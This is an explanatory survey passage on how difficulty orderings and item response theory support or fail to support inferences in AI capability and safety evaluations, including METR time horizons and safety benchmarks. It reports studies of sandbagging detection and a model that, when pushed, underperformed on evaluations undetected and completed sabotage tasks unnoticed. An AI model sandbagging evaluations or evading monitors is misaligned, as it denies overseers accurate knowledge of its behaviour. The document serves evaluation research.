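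Reversals can appear even in tasks that don't involve a famous puzzle. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures a model's *zero-error horizon*, the largest problem size up to which it makes no errors. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2 got every product right up to 126 × 126 but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Its horizon was only four digits for deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, because it failed on 11000.

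The horizon is monotone because a model with no errors on products up to 126 × 126 also has none up to 50 × 50. But Sato had to test all 15,876 products to establish the horizon of 126, so this monotonicity doesn't reduce the testing needed. Results from smaller models show that testing fewer products could miss errors on easy ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 76 percent of products up to 99 × 99 right but answered 42 for 1 × 21. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions both got 98.6 percent right over that range, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

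Sato's models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning or a calculator, so the results understate what the models can do with either. A horizon applies only to the exact prompt used. Rewording the instruction moved the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon from 26 to as high as 43.

### Whose difficulty

Each of these studies needed a way to rank questions by difficulty. An evaluator can collect human judgments before testing any model, but different questions are hard for people and for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared the two on 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. It used results from 10,000 human solvers for each puzzle and ran 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on the same puzzles. The rank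 correlation between human and model difficulty was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order. Between 83 and 91 percent of people found "data," "loll" and "acai," while 94 to 98 percent of the model runs missed them.

The mismatch can be much larger. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 percent on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. A ranking by human difficulty would have placed these tasks far below many problems that both models solve.

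The time or number of steps a solution takes is a more objective measure of difficulty, and METR uses solution time to calculate the time horizons it reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that completed half of the software tasks that take 2.5 hours but less than a quarter of those that take four hours. Newer models do better, but the steep drop shows that time tracks difficulty well on average. The number of steps is a weaker guide. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, each additional step in the solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, which would raise a 10 percent error rate to 12 percent. When the models were analyzed separately, the effect was clear for only three of the 11.

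A third option is to define difficulty by the models' own results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six public tests and used item response theory to estimate how hard each question was. Qwen3 models whose results were not used in the estimates still did worse at each higher level of estimated difficulty. The estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The correlation between a question's number of steps and its estimated difficulty was 0.49 on one set of school math problems and −0.08 on a set of competition problems.

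Kordi and colleagues used this order to study training. They split each test into ten levels, trained a model on one level and tested it on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels, and at distant levels it sometimes left the model worse than it was with no extra training. Yang and colleagues had found a more encouraging pattern, in which Llama 3 8B generally became more consistent as the share of hard problems in its training data rose, up to 80 percent. They compared only two levels within one set of school math problems, which may be too narrow a range to show the declines that Kordi and colleagues saw. Neither experiment shows what a finished model's pass on a hard question implies, but they give little reason to assume that training a model on hard problems is enough to prepare it for easy ones.

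A difficulty ranking based on many models can also be wrong for any one of them. In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) gave AI agents 400 conversations between software developers and asked them to find the document that someone had mentioned indirectly, as in "the fix discussed yesterday." The best agent succeeded 67 percent of the time, and no agent solved 18.5 percent of the cases. The remaining cases had "no single ordering of difficulty," because weaker agents solved some that stronger ones failed.

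Questions that are equally hard by any reasonable standard can also produce opposite results. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They tried four pairs of small numbers, with 60 attempts at each. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better overall but still varied widely. Passing a question at one level of difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee passing others at the same level, let alone all the easier ones.

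Some of this variation disappears if the evaluator accounts for what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and how unusual the question is. The ratings give a partial order of these questions and can rank new ones too. They also predicted which questions each of 15 models would get right, and did this better than the alternatives on unfamiliar tasks. The predictions are probabilities, so they help an evaluator choose which easy questions to test but don't justify skipping easy questions altogether.

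### When the hard task contains the easy one

The inference from passing a hard task to passing an easy one is strongest when the hard task cannot be completed without doing the easy one. Suppose a test consists of ten additions, and a model passes only if all ten answers are right. A model that passes has done each addition correctly, whatever its general ability. If a model gets each addition right 98 percent of the time, independently, it passes the test 82 percent of the time. The test is harder than a single addition only because it has more chances for error.

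Passing a hard task shows only what the model did on that occasion. In one of Yang and colleagues' writing tasks, the easy instruction asks for a riddle without commas, and the hard version also requires at least six sentences. Any text that satisfies the hard instruction also satisfies the easy one. But a model given the easy instruction writes a new riddle, which may contain a comma. GPT-4 Turbo's consistency score on the writing tasks was 91.8 percent.

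A model that solves the hard task 90 percent of the time must do the necessary step correctly at least 90 percent of the time while working on that task. This doesn't prove how often it will do the step correctly when asked for it alone, because the prompt is different. The easy task may even require something the hard one doesn't. For example, to answer the easy question correctly, GPT-4 had to know when to stop, but it took an unnecessary extra step.

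A single success may be luck, so repeated runs matter too. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 74.3 percent of the time, but its score for consistency across repeated runs was 16.3 points lower.

A right answer also doesn't always show that the model did the step, because the model may have remembered the answer, guessed it or found a way around the intended reasoning. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but it reused the argument from the original puzzle and never found the simple pairing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses an automated judge to look for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to contest and research-level problems by 11 models. An evaluator has to check the working as well as the answer before inferring from a pass on a hard task that the model did a particular step.

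Passing some hard safety tests requires passing easier ones. For example, an AI agent that finishes a long job without exceeding its permissions has stayed within them at every stage. Jailbreak tests usually don't work this way. A model that refuses a request disguised as a scene in a play hasn't been tested on the plain request, and it may have refused because of the disguise.

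## Statistical models of difficulty in safety benchmarks

The requests in most safety benchmarks don't contain one another, so researchers can't tell from the wording alone which is harder. They can instead estimate difficulty from the results of many models. The strictest method comes from attitude surveys, which the social scientist Louis Guttman studied in the 1940s. On a *Guttman scale*, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. For example, a person who would welcome an immigrant into the family should also accept one as a neighbor, and a person who would accept one as a neighbor should also accept one as a fellow citizen.

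Ten pass-or-fail items have 1,024 possible patterns of results, but only 11 fit a given Guttman scale, one for each score from 0 to 10. The score alone therefore determines which items a model passed. A Guttman scale requires every model in the group to follow the same order of difficulty, so two models with the same score must pass the same items.

A single stray result breaks a Guttman scale, and real results always contain some. Item response theory (IRT) therefore replaces certain passes with probabilities.

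### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. The chance of a pass is

*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A language model has a 50 percent chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73 percent chance if the item is one unit easier. In a safety benchmark, a pass often means refusing a harmful request, so "ability" means the model's tendency to give the response the benchmark counts as safe.

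Under the Rasch model, an easier item has a higher chance of a pass for every language model, whatever its ability. The order of difficulty therefore holds for probabilities, but individual results can still reverse it. Suppose a language model passes exactly one of two items whose difficulties differ by *g*. If the two results are independent once ability is fixed, the odds that it passed the harder item are

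*e*^(θ − *b*(hard)) / *e*^(θ − *b*(easy)) = *e*^(−*g*).

Under the Rasch model, if a network passes exactly one of two items, the probability that it passed the harder one depends on the difference in difficulty between the items and not on the network's ability. This probability is 27 percent when the difficulties differ by one unit and 5 percent when they differ by three.

### Crossing curves

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* to each item, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

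*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Suppose item A has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and item B has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Item A has the higher difficulty parameter *b*, but whether it is harder than item B depends on the test-taker's ability.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing A (*b* = 1) | Chance of passing B (*b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% |

The curves cross where 2(θ − 1) = 0.5θ, which gives θ ≈ 1.33. Above that point, the nominally harder item is easier. At an ability of 3, a language model is about 12 times as likely to pass A and fail B as to fail A and pass B. An evaluator who skipped B after a pass on A would miss a failure about 18 percent of the time.

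Any two items with different discriminations have curves that cross exactly once, at

θ = (*a*₁*b*₁ − *a*₂*b*₂) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂).

The crossing matters only if some real models have abilities beyond it. Researchers usually scale abilities so that most lie between −3 and 3. If A's discrimination were 0.55 instead of 2, the curves would cross at 11, and A would be harder for every model anyone is likely to test. High discrimination is not a problem in itself, because if every item's discrimination grew without limit, each curve would become a step and the items would form a Guttman scale.

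Both IRT models assume that the chance of passing any given item rises with ability, which here means safety. This is monotonicity across models, but an evaluator who wants to skip easy tests needs monotonicity across items for a single model, which the two-parameter IRT model doesn't provide.

### Unequal items in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They collected one response per item at temperature 0 and kept 5,067 items on which the models differed. In every benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold across items, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all items discriminate equally.

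If one item discriminates ten times as sharply as another, their curves almost certainly cross within the ability range of real models. By the formula, the crossing is at the sharper item's difficulty plus a ninth of the gap between the two difficulties, so it falls within that range whenever the sharper item is neither trivial nor nearly impossible for those models.

Identifying the particular items that cross is harder. The Rasch model still had the better Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters heavily, on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the BIC's penalty, since the two-parameter model adds hundreds of parameters and they had only about 170 models per benchmark to estimate them from. They also picked the 25 most discriminating items using half of the models and refitted them on the other half. On HarmBench, a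 set of harmful requests, those items kept only 38 percent of their apparent discrimination. Adding a penalty on extreme values raised this to 76 percent, and the main results use that version.

The same data allow a more direct check of the Guttman scale. Among 134 models with complete results, 41 pairs were too similar on every benchmark for a 40-item test to distinguish. If the benchmarks were perfect Guttman scales, the two models in each pair would pass almost the same items. Instead, they had different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this difference is noise, because repeated runs of the same model also differed, on a median of 2.8 percent of items on one benchmark and 25 percent on another, where the automated scoring was very sensitive to small changes in wording.

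### How many dimensions safety has

Items can also fall out of order because they measure different things. *Factor analysis* estimates a few underlying scores, or factors, that could explain why results on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained 47 percent of the variation in ability between models, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent.

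| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless ones), in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Scores on it had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness had almost no relation to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

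The third factor is less certain than the other two. Some criteria supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only benchmarks in the set scored by string matching, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

A single benchmark can also mix several behaviors. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of its four relevant datasets, models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average, which left too little variation to analyze. The fourth, HarmBench, had 81 models and 398 items. Half the items are direct requests, a quarter place the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

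They hid a fifth of the results, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They measured the error with log-loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical value of *p*.

| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
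|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three types of request, Rasch | 0.263 | 77% |
| Three types of request, two-parameter | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm topics, two-parameter | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter model gives each item a minimum chance of a pass, however low the ability. It was the best one-dimensional model, but a model that separated the three types of request did better in all five repetitions of the experiment.

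The first row makes a one-dimensional model look worse than it is. The Rasch model is the two-parameter model with every discrimination set to 1, so the best two-parameter fit to the training results can't be worse than the Rasch fit. The published fit statistics imply that the reported two-parameter fit was much worse, so the fitting program evidently missed the best solution. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258.

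Much of that remaining difference comes from copyright. Ability on direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with ability on contextual requests, while ability on copyright requests had correlations of 0.451 with direct and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorized it in training. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests improved log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, though it did so in every repetition.

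The researchers also checked whether the items had the same relative difficulty for models from different developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability differed on 13 of the 398 items by more than chance would explain. When the researchers instead matched models on their ability to refuse each type of request, only one item still differed. A single order of difficulty for all of HarmBench would thus misrank different items for different developers' models. The comparison covers only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on narrower abilities could hide real differences between developers as well as remove false ones.

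### The same requests in ten languages

Some evidence favors a single dimension. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on the 315 prompts of MultiJail, a dataset meant to contain only harmful requests. They used ten languages and collected ten responses per prompt. In a one-dimensional dataset, the first factor should be much stronger than the second. In MultiJail it was 7.37 times as strong, well above the usual threshold of 3, but in a second dataset, XSafety, it was only 3.31 times as strong, which they call borderline.

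The two sets of findings are compatible. MultiJail always counts a refusal as safe, even though GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless. The dataset doesn't separately test truthfulness or wrongful refusal of harmless requests, so the trade-off that split the larger set of benchmarks could not appear. The 61 configurations also come from just 16 models run with different sampling settings. The MultiJail analysis also used ten responses per prompt. In a simulation with only one true dimension, Zhang and colleagues found that the main component explained 24 percent of the variation with one response per prompt and 73 percent with ten. Single responses can therefore make results look more complicated than they are. The factor analysis across eight benchmarks is less affected by this problem because each of its ability estimates combined hundreds of items.

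Even if refusal is one-dimensional, the items that measure it may not have a fixed order of difficulty. Item discrimination in MultiJail ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, so many of the item response curves must cross.

To separate the effects of language, Zhang and colleagues expanded the two-parameter model. The chance that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

σ(*a*ᵢ[(θⱼ + δ) − (*b*ᵢ + γ + τ)]).

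Here δ is the model's gain or loss of ability in that language, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. All three are zero in English.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 versions of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Counting each underlying model once, six of the 16 underlying models were least safe in English. Earlier studies had found that models were less safe in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese, but these results show that a model that passes in Swahili may still need a test in English. The prompts succeeded against Grok 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Grok rarely misunderstood the other languages, and correcting for its misunderstandings changed the success rates by less than one percentage point.

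The prompts' order of difficulty also changed with language. Zhang and colleagues used 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed stable to put the languages on one scale. They found that 44 percent of the other 275 were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34 percent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 percent in the remaining languages. Some of the largest shifts came from translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car." But translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, and native speakers found other prompts that had lost their threatening tone or referred to something unfamiliar in the culture.

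### Shorter tests without a fixed order

IRT can still reduce the number of tests, because estimating a model's ability doesn't require a Guttman scale. An item's *Fisher information* measures how much its result narrows the estimate:

*a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing it. When ability equals the item's difficulty, item A from the earlier example gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 and item B gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so one item like A gives as much information as 16 like B. An *adaptive test* presents the most informative item, updates the estimate of ability, and repeats. This resembles binary search, except that each answer shifts an estimate instead of ruling out half of the possibilities.

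Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this on six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough to rank ten new models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On most of the other benchmarks, reaching 0.90 took 5 to 20 percent of the items. Random items worked as well as carefully selected ones on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items reached 0.90 while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

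Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more success on HarmBench. Ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones. But with 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of their eight benchmarks. The two studies used different models, scoring methods and measures of success, any of which could explain the difference.

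A short test of this kind reproduces a model's score or ranking, but six items can't show which of the other 5,688 the model would fail. The method also favors items that divide the models, so it tends to skip an item that only one model fails.

The difficulty values don't automatically carry over to new models either, because, as Spagliardi and colleagues warn, an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models tested. The meaning of "ability" also changes between benchmarks. WMDP, one of their six benchmarks, tests biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon and counts wrong answers as safe, so a high "safety ability" there means knowing less biology.

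### Detecting improbable patterns

Reversals can be a useful warning sign. *Person-fit* statistics measure how unlikely a test-taker's pattern of results is, given its estimated ability. Suppose four items follow the Rasch model with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and two models each pass two of them. Both have an estimated ability of 0. The first model passes the two easiest items, a pattern with a probability of 41 percent. The second passes the two hardest, which has a probability of 0.1 percent and is about 400 times less likely.

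Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this idea to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model changes its behavior during a test to hide how it normally behaves. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied either to every item (*uniform* sandbagging) or only to the type of harm the model handled worst or to prompts containing a trigger phrase (*selective* sandbagging). The detection method flagged any run whose pattern was less likely than those of 90 percent of ordinary models, giving a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

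| Type of sandbagging | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Selective, weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Selective, trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective caution makes a model pass some hard items while it still fails easier ones. Uniform caution improves results on all items, so the model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability, and an auditor needs an earlier estimate of its ability to detect the change. Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, and comparing a new 40-item test with the earlier estimate caught 84 percent of uniform runs. Combining this comparison with a check for passed hard items and failed easier ones caught between 94 and 97 percent of each type.

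A flag is weak evidence if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively. The person-fit test would flag about nine of them and 99 of the others, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The experiments also used models following an instruction to be cautious, whereas a model trained to evade the test could spread its changes to keep its response pattern plausible.

A model can pass the test even if its results are not monotone, because the cutoff is based on the patterns of real models, which contain many reversals. A model passes if its pattern is no more unusual than most others.

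### Too much caution and too little

The two-parameter model assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but too much or too little of a tendency such as caution can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that avoids risk too strongly takes the $10, and one that seeks risk too strongly takes the chance of $500, which is worth only $5 on average.

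They therefore give each item an *ideal band*, a range of the tendency θ from a lower limit *L* to an upper limit *U*. The chance of success is the product of a rising curve and a falling one:

*P* = *A* × σ(*a*′(θ − *L*)) × σ(*a*′(*U* − θ)).

The factor *A* makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. With *r* as half the band's width,

*A* = 1/σ(*a*′*r*)² and *a*′ = *a* + *e*^(1/*r*) − 1.

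The second formula makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow, which keeps the chance of choosing correctly close to one half at both limits. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place the limits for the money question at −3 and 1, where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk. With *a* = 1, the chance is 100 percent at −1, about 54 percent at either limit and 4 percent at 3. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the falling curve is always 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

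The acceptable range of caution for a chatbot depends on the request. For a plainly harmful request, the range has only a lower limit, because no amount of caution is too much. For a harmless request, it has only an upper limit. A question about a dangerous dose of painkillers can have both, since too little caution may help someone plan an overdose and too much may delay a parent in an emergency. This would explain why HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard results move in opposite directions, and why strengthening a model's internal refusal signal eventually made it fail every harmless request.

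Ideal bands are only partially ordered. If their limits were sharp, a model inside the band from 0 to 1 would also be inside the band from −3 to 4, so passing the item with the narrower band would guarantee passing the other. Bands from −3 to 1 and from 0 to 4 overlap, but neither contains the other. A model at −2 would pass only the first item and a model at 3 only the second, so passing either item would not guarantee passing the other.

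To test the approach, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band using a written scale from −3 to 3. The researchers then used system prompts to push 12 models to seven levels of each tendency. The measured tendency usually followed the instruction, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 combinations of model and tendency. But one Qwen 3 model had correlations of only 0.41 for risk and 0.30 for seeking company, and its measured tendency did not rise steadily with the instructed level.

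They also tested whether the bands help predict new results. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, they compared a predictor that used 18 ratings of the abilities each question required with one that also used the band for answering beyond one's knowledge. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Adding the band raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six other benchmarks, adding bands for three of the tendencies raised the score by 0.019 when the predictor had not seen the benchmark in training, and made no clear difference when it had. Ideal bands therefore add only a little information. None of the experiments measured how models handle harmful requests, where the trade-off between two kinds of error may be larger.

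### Whether a narrower behavior could form a scale

These results are evidence against a single scale for all of safety, but a narrower behavior, such as refusing direct requests for help with one kind of crime, might still have a stable order of difficulty. The HarmBench analysis offers some support for this. Once Stewart and colleagues had separated the three types of request, the Rasch model, in which curves never cross, predicted results almost as well as the two-parameter model (log-loss of 0.263 versus 0.258) and had a better BIC. Differences in discrimination may therefore matter less within each type than they seem to across a whole benchmark.

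Psychologists can directly measure whether people agree on an order of items. *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory* describes one such measure, the coefficient *H*ᵀ. For each pair of test-takers, it compares the number of items both passed with the largest number their scores allow, after subtracting the number expected by chance from each. It equals 1 on a perfect Guttman scale, where the higher scorer in any pair passes every item the lower scorer passes. *H*ᵀ is −0.5 for the three invented networks at the start of this reference, even though their average results fell steadily from easy to hard.

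*A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, a study of a reasoning test, treats a value below 0.3 as no usable order and a value of 0.5 or more as a strong one. The paper notes that a stable order would let an examiner stop after a person fails several items, since the remaining ones are harder. Skipping easy tests after a model passes a hard one relies on the same inference in the other direction.

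Human questionnaires can fall on either side of these thresholds. *First aid self-efficacy* measured people's confidence in their ability to give first aid and found an *H*ᵀ of 0.57. *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure* studied six questions about psychological distress in 6,450 older people in China. The score on every question rose with overall distress, but *H*ᵀ was only 0.09, so people didn't agree on which signs of distress were more severe. A safety benchmark could likewise measure one real tendency even if its items have no order that an evaluator could use.

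Neither Fonseca Rivera and colleagues nor Stewart and colleagues report *H*ᵀ, although both have the results needed to calculate it. A high value would not be enough by itself, because *H*ᵀ also rises when the items are far apart in difficulty. Adding a few trivial requests and a few nearly impossible ones would raise it without improving the order of the requests in between.

A convincing test would start with one behavior and an order of requests fixed in advance. Researchers would run each request many times and check that the order stays the same across developers and languages. They would then count reversals in new models that weren't used to choose the order. The test should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

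## Difficulty-ordered tests in decisions about models

Developers and outside evaluators rely on orders of difficulty in two kinds of decision. To assess dangerous abilities, evaluators give a model easier *proxy tasks*, such as breaking into a simulated network, because nobody can safely let it attack a real power grid. If it fails, they conclude that it probably can't do the dangerous task either. To assess behavior, they put a model through a severe *stress test*, such as weeks of expert jailbreak attempts, and treat a pass as evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use.

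### Where evaluators use these inferences

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An inability argument is a safety case based on failed proxy tasks. METR's late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is partly an inability argument. METR judged that the model was unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive outside human control, partly because its time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR also noted that the model was an incremental improvement, with no critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access.

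A model's time horizon supports the judgment that it cannot fully automate AI research only if automating research is harder for the model than the software tasks it already fails. This assumption is plausible because research includes many long software tasks, but it becomes less useful as models stop failing the tasks used to test them. In its November 2026 summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it said it was uncertain. METR did not treat success on hard checkable tasks as proof of success on everything else. It reports on its time-horizon page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is judged as a whole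 instead of by an automatic check.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra relies less on difficulty order than it could have. OpenAI attacked the model with its newest automated jailbreaking tools and reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reran jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, which would have been unnecessary if resisting a new attack guaranteed resistance to older, presumably weaker ones.

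OpenAI's severe and ordinary tests also ranked the two models differently. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI concluded that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. These results are compatible because the first test measures what a model can hide when told to, and the second measures what it tends to do. A severe test of one property therefore can't replace a mild test of the other.

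### One kind of reversal, two error rates

"If a model passes the hard task, it passes the easy one" and "if a model fails the easy task, it fails the hard one" are contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent. A single reversal, in which a model passes the hard task but fails the easy one, refutes both. Neither implies that a model that passes the easy task will pass the hard one.

When the claim holds most of the time but not always, the two inferences can have very different error rates. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 pairs of tasks, each with an easy task and a hard one. The model passes 60 percent of the hard tasks and fails 15 percent of the easy ones. In 8 percent of the pairs where it passes the hard task, it fails the easy one.

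| | Passes hard task | Fails hard task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes easy task | 552 | 298 | 850 |
| Fails easy task | 48 | 102 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who infers an easy pass from a hard pass is wrong in 48 of the 600 hard passes, or 8 percent of the time. Inferring inability from an easy failure is wrong in the same 48 reversals, but there are only 150 easy failures, so the error rate is 32 percent.

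Each result is still evidence about the other. A hard pass lowers the chance of an easy failure from 15 to 8 percent, and an easy failure lowers the chance of a hard pass from 60 to 32 percent. Bayes' rule requires both chances to fall by the same factor, here 0.53. But a 32 percent chance that the model can do the dangerous task is too high to conclude from an easy failure that it can't.

The inability argument works better for weak models. If the model passed only 2 percent of the hard tasks, and 8 percent of those passes came with an easy failure, there would be 1.6 reversals per 1,000 pairs, or about 1 percent of the 150 easy failures. The argument could therefore work for years with weak models and then become unreliable with stronger ones, even though the share of hard passes that come with an easy failure never changed.

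### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, put the leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. As METR (2026) explains, each model's curve of success against human task time has two parameters. One is *h*, the 50 percent time horizon, and the other is β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* is

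*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

For a model with an *h* of 137 minutes and a β of 1, the predicted success rate is 36 percent on a four-hour task and 96 percent on a five-minute one. The 80 percent horizon is 34 minutes, and the 99 percent horizon is 83 seconds. So even if the curve is exactly right, a time horizon of more than two hours doesn't mean that the model is reliable on tasks that take a few minutes.

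The curve can't rise with task length, so fitting it doesn't test whether longer tasks are harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the models, then compared this with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, but difficulty hardly changed with length between about two and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

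In that range, an evaluator can infer almost nothing from the difficulty order. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a 30-minute task and the same chance of passing a two-minute one, and the results are independent, it will fail the shorter task half the time that it passes the longer one.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve is more flexible than METR's, but it too can only flatten, not reverse. If 20-minute tasks were slightly easier for models than five-minute tasks, the fitted curve would be flat between them. Their results therefore show that the order is weak between two and 30 minutes, but the curve alone can't show whether that order reverses.

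They also found that task length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model. If repeated runs of a model on the same task were independent, with the success rates that the simpler curve predicts, about 60 percent of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. In the data, 83 percent were. A model's result on one two-hour task therefore predicts its next attempt at that task well, but predicts its results on other tasks of the same length less well.

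The time a task takes humans is a worse predictor of model success in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it had little relation to model success on tasks about understanding video, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it predicted little across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. An inability argument has to extend the pattern in today's software tasks to much longer ones, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern will continue there.

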